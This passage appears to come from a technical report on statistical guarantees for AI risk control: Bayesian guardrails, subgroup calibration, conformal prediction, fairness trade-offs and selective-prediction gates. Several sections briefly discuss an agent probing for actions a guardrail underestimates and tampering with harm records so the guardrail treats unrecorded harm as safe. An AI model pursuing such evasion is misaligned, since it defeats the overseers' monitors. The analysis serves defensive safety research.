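The average risk, which is the sum of the products, is about 1.4%. If the operator blocks actions with a risk above 10%, a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion.

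The first of the two bounds applies when the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest product in the last column and uses that theory's chance of harm as the bound. Here that theory is the backup theory, so the bound is 90% and the guardrail blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the true risk is never higher than this bound. The proof assumes that the set of theories is countable, that it includes the true theory with a prior above zero, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. An operator can't tell from the proof how much data is enough, so they can't tell when the guarantee has started to apply.

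The second bound allows observations to depend on each other, as they do when an agent learns from what has happened and changes its behaviour. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and chooses a cut-off $\kappa$. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least $\kappa$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\mathcal{T}_\kappa$ is the set of theories it keeps and $\tau^*$ is the true theory, then for any action $x$

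$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_\kappa} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau).$$

With a cut-off of 5%, the guardrail in the example drops the backup theory and gets a bound of 5%, so it allows the deletion. With a cut-off of 0.5%, it keeps all three theories and gets a bound of 90%, so it blocks the deletion.

To get a guarantee, the operator chooses an acceptable probability $\epsilon$ that the bound ever fails, then sets $\kappa$ below $\epsilon\,P(\tau^*)$. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the bound then holds for all actions at all times. This is much stronger than marginal coverage, which allows 5% of the individual statements to be wrong. The guarantee works because the posterior probability of the true theory is unlikely to ever fall far below its prior. For example, the chance that it ever falls below 5% of its prior is at most 5%.

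### What the prior has to contain

Both bounds require the true theory to be among those the guardrail considers. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when it isn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two theories considered are that it favours heads by some amount and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior never stops swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

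The second bound also depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. If that prior is one in 1,000 and the operator accepts a 5% chance of failure, the cut-off has to be below one in 20,000. For a theory of the real world, the prior could be far smaller. A common choice of prior halves the probability for every extra bit needed to describe a theory, so a theory that takes 1,000 bits has a prior of about $10^{-301}$. The cut-off would have to be smaller still, and the guardrail would have to take into account theories that the evidence has made extremely unlikely.

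The Bayesian approach also doesn't remove the problem of exceptions. Suppose a theory matches the true one except that it predicts disaster from one future action. With continuous inputs, the first bound excludes this theory by assumption, because it predicts the same distribution of observations as the true one. The second bound allows it. Until someone takes that action, no evidence will favor either theory over the other, so their relative probability stays at its prior value. If the prior gives such exceptions substantial probability, the guardrail will block many harmless actions, but if the prior rules them out, the guardrail can miss a real exception.

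This seems more honest than claiming a guarantee without assumptions, because people can at least inspect the prior and argue about it. But the guarantee for a single decision is only as good as the prior, and more testing can't fix a prior that excludes the truth.

### The exploding bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown rewards. There were ten actions, each with ten features that were either present or absent. A hidden pattern determined which features counted, and an action's average reward was the number of those features it had. The agent saw the features but had to learn the pattern from the rewards, which included random noise.

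The bandit exploded if a reward went above a threshold, which was about the average reward of the best action in a typical episode. The most profitable actions were therefore also the most dangerous. This represents situations where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. An episode ended when the bandit exploded, when the guardrail rejected every action, or after 25 steps.

There are 1,024 possible patterns, so the guardrail had 1,024 theories with equal prior probability. It was guaranteed to be considering the true one, and it could calculate every posterior exactly. The researchers compared the two pessimistic guardrails with one that used the average risk and one that cheated by using the true risk. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, they found roughly this:

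| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True risk (cheating) | Near zero with a strict risk limit, high with a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the average risk |
| Average risk | Zero with a strict limit, frequent with a looser one | Generally lower than with the true risk |
| Second bound, cut-off near 0 | Low | Low, because it rejected almost everything |
| Second bound, middling cut-off | Similar to the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse | Similar to the average risk |
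| Second bound, cut-off near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower as early deaths cut episodes short |
| First bound | Low | Low |

The first bound assumes independence, which did not hold here because the agent's choices depended on earlier rewards. This bound ended up about as cautious as the second bound with a very low cut-off.

These results don't clearly show that pessimism is worth the trouble. With a middling cut-off, the second bound was not consistently better than the average risk, which is easier to calculate. With a prior of 1/1,024 on each theory, the mathematical guarantee disappears once the cut-off is above about 0.001, so it probably didn't cover the settings that let the agent earn a reasonable reward.

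The researchers also checked how often the second bound was at least as high as the true risk. With larger cut-offs, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a 50% chance of exploding, the bound was usually too low when the cut-off was large. As with marginal coverage, the overall rate was high because the bound held more often for less dangerous actions.

The cheating guardrail failed for a different reason. It used the exact risk of every action, but a limit of 10% per action still allows many deaths over 25 steps. If each action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion during the episode would be $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. Keeping this below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

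### From one query to a whole deployment

A more recent paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), treats the two kinds of risk separately. It develops the theory of the Scientist AI's predictor, which learns from data that distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true". Training never rewards the predictor for how its predictions affect the world. The aim is to get honest risk estimates from a system that has no reason to influence what happens.

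Its guardrail uses *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of a specified harm. For each query, the guardrail withholds the system's answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold, compared with giving no answer. A second threshold, $A_{\text{safe}}$, limits how much the entire deployment can raise the log-odds of harm, compared with a system that never answers.

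A system can meet the first threshold without meeting the second. Suppose the background chance of a harm is one in a million, and each answer adds just under 0.01 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds by about 1.01. If these effects add up, 1,000 answers add about 10 to the log-odds. This multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the chance of harm to about 2%.

Bengio and colleagues say that many individually acceptable answers could combine in this way, and that someone has to check or assume that the whole deployment stays within its limit. They suggest dividing the total allowance among the answers or keeping a running account of how much the system has used. In the example, dividing a total allowance of 1 among 1,000 answers would leave 0.001 for each. This division is valid only if the relationship between the effects of single answers and their combined effect is known, and they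 leave establishing that relationship to future work.

The comparison also treats giving no answer as the safe option. This is often reasonable, but a system that refuses to tell someone how to treat a severe allergic reaction could cause harm. The paper notes that such cases need a separate analysis.

The paper's main theorem is about training, and it doesn't bound the error in any particular estimate. It calls a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would exceed $A_{\text{safe}}$, and shows that

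$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share.

They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated mistakes. For example, a chatbot might seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the authors present this figure only as an illustration. If the mistakes had a common cause, such as a failure to recognize one kind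 of manipulation, the share could be far larger.

Neither number in the theorem can be calculated in practice, and the inequality follows almost immediately from the assumption that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is limited. So the paper is probably more useful as a list of what a developer would need to show than as evidence that a particular system is safe. It also leaves out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, which may be the main concern for an operator reviewing one proposed action. Even a perfect predictor would match only what the prior and data support, and the data may be too limited to reveal a new hazard.

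### Overcaution and approximation error

Two problems make these bounds hard to use in a working guardrail, and solving one tends to make the other worse. The first is overcaution. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives no limit on how far its bounds can overestimate the risk, and notes that some simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful however much data there is. It suggests that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour for the agent. This would provide evidence that certain actions are harmless, but it wouldn't help much with actions no mentor has tried.

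The second is that nobody can calculate exact posteriors over realistic theories. The researchers would train a neural network to estimate them, and the guardrail would also need to search for a pessimistic theory each time the agent proposed an action. Missing one theory can leave the pessimistic bound offering no protection. In the folder example, if the search overlooks the backup theory, the bound falls from 90% to 5%, while the average risk falls only from 1.4% to about 0.5%.

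A safety margin can compensate for known errors, and the 2026 paper recommends one. But the margin has to be larger than the error, and the allowance for each answer may be very small. If the total allowance leaves 0.001 per answer and the predictor's estimates can be off by 0.05, the guardrail can't establish that any answer is within its allowance, so it would have to withhold every answer.

An agent may also search for actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that independently tries 1,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An agent that learns what kinds of action get through would need fewer attempts. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. It is serious because a network that is accurate on ordinary actions can still be wrong about actions chosen to fool it.

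Errors in recording harm cause a similar problem. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system records harm. The two make the same predictions until the recording fails, so earlier data can't show which one the guardrail should use. With a low enough cut-off, the guardrail will probably keep both. If the first theory also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first tampering attempt. If an attempt succeeded, the data would favour the theory about recorded harm, and the guardrail could come to treat unrecorded harm as safe.

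## Guarantees for subgroups

A guardrail that relies on a prior can fail if the prior excludes the true hypothesis. A developer who only wants a guarantee for certain kinds of case, such as medical questions or requests in Spanish, can get one with much weaker assumptions, but has to name the groups in advance and collect enough labelled cases from each.

### How many cases it takes to notice a bad group

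Suppose an AI agent manages bank customers' accounts, and a risk score gives every decision a 1% chance of failing. Exactly 1% do fail, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But 1% of the decisions involve joint accounts, and those fail 10% of the time. In a million decisions, joint accounts produce 1,000 failures instead of the expected 100. The other decisions fail slightly less often than predicted (0.91% of the time), which offsets the extra failures on joint accounts.

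It takes few cases to notice this if someone thinks to look. Say a tester labels 61 joint-account decisions and raises the alarm if three or more failed. If the true risk were 1%, this would happen only about 2% of the time. With a true risk of 10%, it happens 95% of the time. The same rule needs more cases when failures are rarer:

| Risk score | Group's true failure rate | Group cases needed | Random cases containing that many |
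|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 61 | 6,100 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 630 | 63,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 6,300 | 630,000 |
| One in a million | One in 100,000 | 630,000 | 63 million |

The last column applies only if the tester can't pick out the group before labelling. A bank knows which accounts are joint, so 61 labels are enough.

A tester who checks 1,000 groups this way will get about 23 false alarms even if the score is right about all of them. If the tester raises an alarm only after at least nine failures in 142 cases, the chance of any false alarm falls below 2%, and the test still catches a tenfold understatement 95% of the time. So checking 1,000 groups takes little more than twice as many cases per group as checking one.

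### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest way to guarantee coverage in every group is to divide the cases into non-overlapping groups and give each group its own split conformal threshold, as in the earlier example of harmful requests. Statisticians call this *Mondrian conformal prediction*. The coverage guarantee then holds on average within each group, rather than only on average over all cases.

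*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) does the same for expected losses. If the worst possible loss is 1 and the target is $\alpha$, each group needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ held-out cases, or 99 for a 1% target. A precise threshold takes more cases than this minimum. Under mild conditions, a 5% target puts the expected loss between 3% and 5% with 99 cases, and between 4.8% and 5% with 999.

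A group with too few cases gets the most cautious threshold, even if none of its cases were harmful. Suppose the target is 5% and a group has ten held-out cases, all harmless. If exactly one of the eleven cases, counting the new one, were harmful, the chance that it was the new one would be 1/11, or about 9%, which is above the target. Aldirawi and Guo prove that no deterministic rule can avoid the most cautious threshold here if it uses only the group's own cases and has to work for every exchangeable distribution. A developer could add data from other groups, but would then have to assume that those groups are similar.

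Guarantees are harder to provide when groups overlap. One decision might involve a joint account, a foreign currency and a recent password reset. Twenty such yes/no attributes create about a million combinations, and collecting 99 cases of each would require over 100 million, even if cases were spread evenly across the combinations. One alternative is to set a threshold for each attribute and apply the most cautious one that fits the case. This keeps the guarantee but can make prediction sets much larger than necessary. Aldirawi and Guo compared a similar method with one that calibrates the final prediction set directly and found that neither was always better.

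### Correcting a score until every group is calibrated

*Multicalibration* works on the score itself. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define a score as multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap. The basic algorithm is:

1. Take the cases in one group that have the same score, and compare the score with the share that failed.
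2. Do this for every group and every score, and find the largest discrepancy, taking into account how many cases it affects.
3. Replace the score of those cases with their observed failure rate.
4. Repeat until no discrepancy is above a chosen tolerance.

In the bank example, the algorithm raises the score for joint accounts from 1% to 10%. The remaining cases scored at 1% fail 0.91% of the time, so a second correction can lower them. A correction for one group may disturb another, but the process still has to end, because every correction reduces the Brier score by

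$$\text{share of cases affected} \times (\text{old score} - \text{observed rate})^2.$$

The Brier score can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of corrections are possible. Multicalibration also needn't reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated score can have nearly as low a squared error as the best score in any chosen set.

Errors in small groups can easily fall within the tolerance. Correcting the joint accounts improves the Brier score by only $0.01 \times 0.09^2 = 0.000081$. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a definition that allows a group's average squared calibration error to be as high as the tolerance divided by the group's share of cases. With a tolerance of 0.001, a group that makes up 1% of cases can be off by 32 percentage points. The bank's score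 would therefore count as multicalibrated without any correction, so anyone who relies on such a certificate should check how large an error it allows in the smallest group that matters.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) derives how many labelled cases multicalibration needs in the worst case. The number grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted error and each group's error is weighted by its share of cases. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times for overall calibration. If the number of groups is fixed, it takes four times as many for both. The bound for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original algorithm, converted to the same measure, grows as $\varepsilon^{-7}$, so halving the error would take 128 times as many.

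The amount of data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Twenty yes/no attributes, taken four at a time, define 77,520 groups, yet the bound on the data required for all of them is about four times the bound for 20 groups of the same minimum size. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, since the basic algorithm has to search every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can in general avoid a running time that depends substantially on the number of groups.

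Fedorova and colleagues applied multicalibration to the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, starting with groups based on topic. Among computer-security answers with a confidence of 70% to 80%, the corrected score averaged 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the other answers. Average confidence was about 76% for both.

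Adding groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether the model expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, reduced the Brier score by a further 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. These features only have to be statistically related to the score's errors, so the written reasoning doesn't have to be an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

### Conformal prediction for overlapping groups

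Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, bring overlapping groups into conformal prediction by giving each case its own threshold. Every group has an adjustable amount, and a case's threshold is the sum of the amounts for the groups it belongs to. For a new case, the method tries each possible outcome in turn:

1. Assume the outcome is true and calculate the model's error on it.
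2. Add this case to the held-out sample.
3. Choose the amounts that minimise the total *pinball loss*. A case whose error is above its threshold adds $1-\alpha$ times the gap between the two, and a case whose error is below adds $\alpha$ times the gap.
4. Keep the outcome in the prediction set if its error is at or below the case's threshold.

Raising one group's amount slightly lowers the loss by $1-\alpha$ per unit for each case in the group whose error is above its threshold, and raises it by $\alpha$ per unit for each case below. At the minimum these changes balance, so about a share $\alpha$ of each group's cases are misses, whatever other groups its members belong to. The new case went through the same calculation as the held-out ones, so it is no more likely to be a miss than they are.

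If $\mathcal{G}$ is the collection of groups and $n$ the number of held-out cases, the coverage in each group $G$ satisfies

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{covered}\mid G) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(G)}.$$

The lower bound requires only independent draws from one distribution, while the upper bound also requires errors that vary continuously. With 20 groups, 10,000 held-out cases and a 90% target, a group that makes up 10% of cases has between 90% and 92% coverage. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper bound is above 100%, so it doesn't rule out prediction sets too large to be useful. To be informative, the method needs several times as many cases from a group as there are groups, which is still far fewer cases than a million combinations would require.

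But the guarantee applies only to the listed groups, not to their intersections. Suppose joint accounts and foreign-currency payments each make up 10% of decisions, and 1% of decisions involve both. The method could miss that entire 1% and still have 90% coverage in each group.

The same guarantee also covers some changes in use. If the groups are kinds of task, coverage stays at or above the target for any new mix of those tasks, and nobody has to estimate the new mix. The reweighting method described earlier handles only one known or estimated change at a time. Gibbs and colleagues can also handle a much wider range of changes, but then they can only estimate the coverage, not guarantee that it meets the target.

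### Groups defined by the outcome

All these groups depend on things the operator can see before the outcome. A guarantee for medical questions could therefore hold even if every miss were on a harmful one. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the method to groups that depend on both the input and the outcome, such as "harmful medical questions". For each possible outcome, the method finds the groups the case would belong to if that outcome were true and uses the threshold for those groups. It fits the thresholds once, which is much faster than refitting them for every new case.

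The guarantee also applies to the particular held-out sample the developer drew, with a chosen probability $1-\delta$. If a group has a share $\pi$ of cases, its coverage differs from the target by at most $(A+B)/\pi$. The first part, $A$, depends on the number of groups $m$:

$$A = \frac{m}{n} + C\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The second part depends on the confidence required. For coverage targets of at least 50%, it is

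$$B = (1-\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}.$$

$B$ alone guarantees little for small groups. With a million held-out cases, a 90% target and 95% confidence, it allows a deviation of 27 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of cases.

The method did much better in experiments than this worst case suggests. One test used online comments in 16 overlapping groups, defined by the demographic group a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. The method came closest to the target coverage on average with more than about 500 held-out comments per group. With 250, using just two thresholds, one for toxic comments and one for the rest, worked better.

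### Groups nobody named

None of these methods guarantees anything for a group that isn't on the list. If the bank's developer lists languages and currencies but not account types, a score can pass every check and still understate the risk for joint accounts tenfold. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out that ordinary calibration checks treat cases with the same confidence alike, even when the score is too high for some and too low for others.

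Software can do some of the searching. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe a multicalibration method that doesn't require people to specify the groups, which they say practitioners often struggle to do. Meta uses it for hundreds of deployed models. But an automatic search can find a group only if the recorded data distinguish it from other cases and include enough of its failures. It would miss a new type of attack because no failures from that attack have been recorded.

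A score can also be calibrated in every named group without being able to rank the cases within them. Giving every member the group's average risk has the same weakness as giving a whole system one constant score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a lender could score a poor community this way and turn down all the members who would have repaid.

### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

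People often want a score to make each kind of mistake equally often in every group. This was the main issue in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

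Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups being compared have the same failure rate or the score predicts perfectly. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for failures in both groups, and the same average score for successes in both groups.

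A short calculation shows why. Let $b$ be a group's failure rate, $u$ the average score of its failures and $v$ the average score of its successes. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to $b$, so

$$b = b\,u + (1-b)\,v.$$

If $u$ and $v$ are the same for two groups with different values of $b$, this equation must hold for both values. Because it is linear in $b$, this requires $u=1$ and $v=0$, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that settling for approximate versions of the three conditions doesn't remove the conflict.

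Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reaches a similar conclusion about scores that lead to a yes/no label. The 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* gives the equation

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

Here $p$ is the group's failure rate, and PPV is the share of flagged cases that fail. FPR is the share of harmless cases the score flags, and FNR is the share of failures it misses. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. If PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, FPR would have to be 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

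The gap is larger in the bank example. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and half its alarms are correct, both for joint accounts and for other accounts. It must flag 8.9% of harmless joint-account decisions but only 0.7% of other harmless decisions, so good transactions are interrupted about 12 times as often for customers with joint accounts.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates needn't be unfair. They imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another 20%, and is right about both. Sunny days in the rainier city were given a higher chance of rain, but nobody could have identified those days beforehand. The researchers accept that equal error rates may still be the right aim where the data reflect past discrimination. An operator who weighs risk against the cost of a review needs calibrated scores. But false alarms affect particular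 users, and calibration doesn't show that those false alarms are acceptably distributed.

### One case, many groups

Every case belongs to many groups, and their failure rates usually differ. This is the *reference class problem*. Take a medical question asked in a long conversation, and suppose that the four combinations of topic and length are equally common and fail at these rates:

| | Long conversation | Short conversation |
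|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 17% | 3% |
| Other question | 3% | 1% |

One developer scores cases by topic and assigns a 10% risk to medical questions and 2% to the rest. Another scores the same cases by length and assigns a 10% risk to long conversations and 2% to short ones. Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but a short medical conversation has a 10% risk under the first and a 2% risk under the second.

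Using both features would settle this example, but there is always another feature to add. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) explains that a group defined by everything known about a case would contain too few cases to measure its risk. Someone has to choose which features to leave out, and different choices produce different risk estimates.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) concludes that all attempts to derive one person's risk from a group's failure rate run into this problem, though some choices of group are reasonable in practice. He suggests testing a forecaster's probabilities against outcomes over many cases, and rejects judging them by how close they come to an "objective" individual risk. A forecast is valid only relative to the information it uses. Using less information makes forecasts easier to validate but can make them less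 sharp.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models and there is no reason to expect each event to have a single true probability. This may resolve the philosophical question, but an operator with scores of 10% and 2% for the same answer still has to decide whether to release it.

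Roth and colleagues offer a practical way to settle such disagreements. The two developers find a large group of cases where one score is well above the other, and measure how often those cases fail. At most one score can be right about that group, so the developers correct whichever is wrong and look for another disagreement. Each correction lowers the corrected score's squared error, so the process soon ends with two scores that agree on nearly every case. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, and is not much more than it would take to measure the failure rate of a single group containing the same share of cases as the scores are still allowed to disagree on.

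In the example, the scores disagree about short medical conversations and long conversations on other topics. Both groups fail 3% of the time, so the developers change both scores to 3% for those groups. The scores now agree on every case, but they still give long medical conversations a risk of 10%, when their true failure rate is 17%. A further calibration check would catch this error, but in general Roth and colleagues guarantee only that the scores will agree, not that they will be accurate.

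They also discuss "Kasey", who belongs to the 1% of people about whom two models still disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else helps Kasey little. They answer that such cases are rare enough to send to a panel of experts or to decide in the person's favour. A large disagreement between two well-tested scores may also give an AI operator a useful reason for review, even when both risks look low.

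### When the average improves and a group gets worse

Developers of automated vehicles often argue that their cars should be allowed on the road if they cause fewer deaths overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, think a lower net risk is necessary but not enough. They imagine cars that halve total deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign.

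They object in particular to *risk transfer*, where total harm falls but an identifiable group is worse off than before. They cite a researcher's example of a vehicle that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians, for a net gain of 900 lives. The pedestrians bear a new risk so that other people can be safer. A European Commission ethics report similarly recommended that no category of road user face more harm than before.

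An average can also lead people to credit the wrong part of a system. Koopman and Widen describe cars that are 10% safer than the existing fleet only because they all have automatic emergency braking. These cars are more dangerous with the computer driver on than with a human driving, but this does not show up in the comparison with the existing fleet.

The case for net risk is that delay also kills people. Kalra and Groves (2017), as reported by Koopman and Widen, favoured introducing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than human drivers, without waiting for them to be nearly perfect. If a new system would save 900 lives a year overall but cause 100 additional pedestrian deaths, blocking it means accepting 900 more deaths a year. The people who die because of the delay are harder to identify, but their deaths matter just as much. A rule that no group may be worse off also depends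 on how finely people divide the population. With enough groups, almost any large change will harm at least one, and some will appear worse off by chance.

Evidence about groups is also much harder to collect. Koopman and Widen put the American fatality rate at about one death per 74 million miles, at a time when robotaxi companies were each claiming one to three million miles. By the $3/n$ rule, showing a lower rate would take about 222 million miles without a death. Showing it separately for a kind of driving that makes up 1% of miles would take about 22 billion miles in total. So before deployment, nobody could verify compliance with a rule that protects every small group from a higher risk of death. It seems more workable to require a lower net risk, name a few vulnerable groups in advance, and track less severe crashes in those groups, since such crashes are common enough to reveal a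 problem sooner.

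## Blocking the decisions that score as risky

An operator who can recognise risky cases in advance can keep the system from acting on them. A *gate* does this by blocking a decision, or passing it to a person, if its risk score is above a threshold. (The Bayesian guardrail described earlier is a gate that uses a pessimistic bound as its score.)

### From risk scores to a new failure rate

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, of which 1,000 would fail. A gate stops the riskiest 1% and catches 90% of the failures:

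| | Would fail | Would succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,900 | 990,000 |

The *residual failure rate*, the share of all decisions that pass the gate and still fail, is 100 in a million, down from 1,000 in a million without the gate. The improvement comes almost entirely from discrimination, since a gate with random scores would stop only about ten of the 1,000 failures.

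Machine-learning researchers call this *selective prediction*. They usually report the error rate among accepted cases, which is the residual failure rate divided by the share of cases accepted. The two rates are almost equal here (100 in 990,000 versus 100 in a million), but they can differ a lot when a gate stops most decisions, as in the CORA example.

Moving the threshold changes both the error rate and the share accepted, and plotting one against the other gives a *risk-coverage curve*. ("Coverage" here means the share of cases accepted, which is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set.) Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured several points on this curve for a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes and got about 6.5% of them wrong:

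| Target error rate | Share of test images accepted | Error rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

The first refusals are the most useful. By these figures, the network would have been wrong on about 40% of the first 2% of refused images, but on only about 9% of the extra images it refused when the target went from 2% to 1%.

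The curve also depends on the score. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs. When the network accepted 60% of images, its error rate was 10% using its own output as the score and more than 20% using a score based on repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. An operator can set a maximum error rate and accept as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases to accept and minimize the error rate. The second better suits an operator with a fixed number of reviewers.

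### Choosing the threshold

The operator tries different thresholds on a held-out sample to find one that meets a maximum error rate. But the threshold that looks best may have done well on that sample by chance, just as a bad system can pass a test if it gets enough attempts.

Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for the search by requiring stronger evidence at each step. Their method sorts the held-out cases by confidence and repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds, so 5,000 cases take 13 steps. If $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error and $s$ the number of steps, each step gets $\delta/s$. When $k$ of the $n$ accepted cases are wrong, the upper limit on the true error rate is the value of $b$ that solves

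$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j}=\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

With no errors and a single step, this is the $3/n$ rule. With 13 steps, the limit becomes $5.6/n$, so the search nearly doubles the number of clean cases needed. (Each step's threshold depends on the previous result, so dividing by the number of steps may be slightly too generous.)

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, avoid dividing $\delta$ by fixing the order of the tests in advance. They test thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full $\delta$, and stop at the first that fails. The procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. They used this to select safe training data for simulated robots, with 200 labelled examples per task. The method certified a threshold on four of 15 tasks and certified none on the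 other 11.

They note that the guarantee limits the chance that an attempt issues a wrong certificate, not the chance that an issued certificate is wrong. Suppose every available threshold is bad and $\delta$ is 5%. At most one attempt in 20 will produce a certificate, but every certificate will be wrong, so someone who sees only the successful attempts could be badly misled.

Researchers are applying similar methods to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of the chosen threshold separately from how well the score predicts errors, since the threshold can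 be badly chosen even when the score is excellent.

### An example from safety engineering

Safety engineers sometimes put an *uncertainty wrapper* around a machine-learning component. This is a layer of software that leaves the component unchanged but attaches a risk estimate to each output. Suppose a car reads road signs with a camera. Engineers choose conditions that the car can measure while driving, such as rain and darkness, and use past readings to divide them into groups with different error rates. They then use a held-out sample to calculate a 95% upper limit for each group:

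| Conditions | Share of driving | Held-out readings | Errors | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Rain in daylight | 9% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |
| Rain at night | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.7% |

While the car is driving, the wrapper reports the limit for the current conditions. If the car uses only readings with a limit below 0.5%, it slows down in rain at night instead of relying on the camera. If the limits for the other two conditions both hold, weighting them by each condition's share of driving gives a residual failure rate of at most about 0.03%.

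A wrapper can also estimate the chance that the car is in conditions the held-out sample didn't cover, such as a country with different signs. If that chance is 5%, a cautious estimate of the risk is about 5%, even on a dry day.

An operator could do something similar for a language model, with groups based on language, topic and the tools the model can use. But it is much harder to tell whether a prompt is outside the tested range than to tell which country a car is in.

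### What overblocking costs

The gate in the first example stops about ten good decisions for every failure it catches, which may be well worth it. At the costs used earlier (1 for a review and 100 for a failure), the operator spends 10,000 on reviews to prevent 90,000 in losses, if reviewers catch every failure sent to them. If stopping another 1% of decisions would catch half of the remaining 100 failures, it would cost another 10,000 and prevent only 5,000 in losses. That would be worthwhile only if a failure cost more than 200 times as much as a review.

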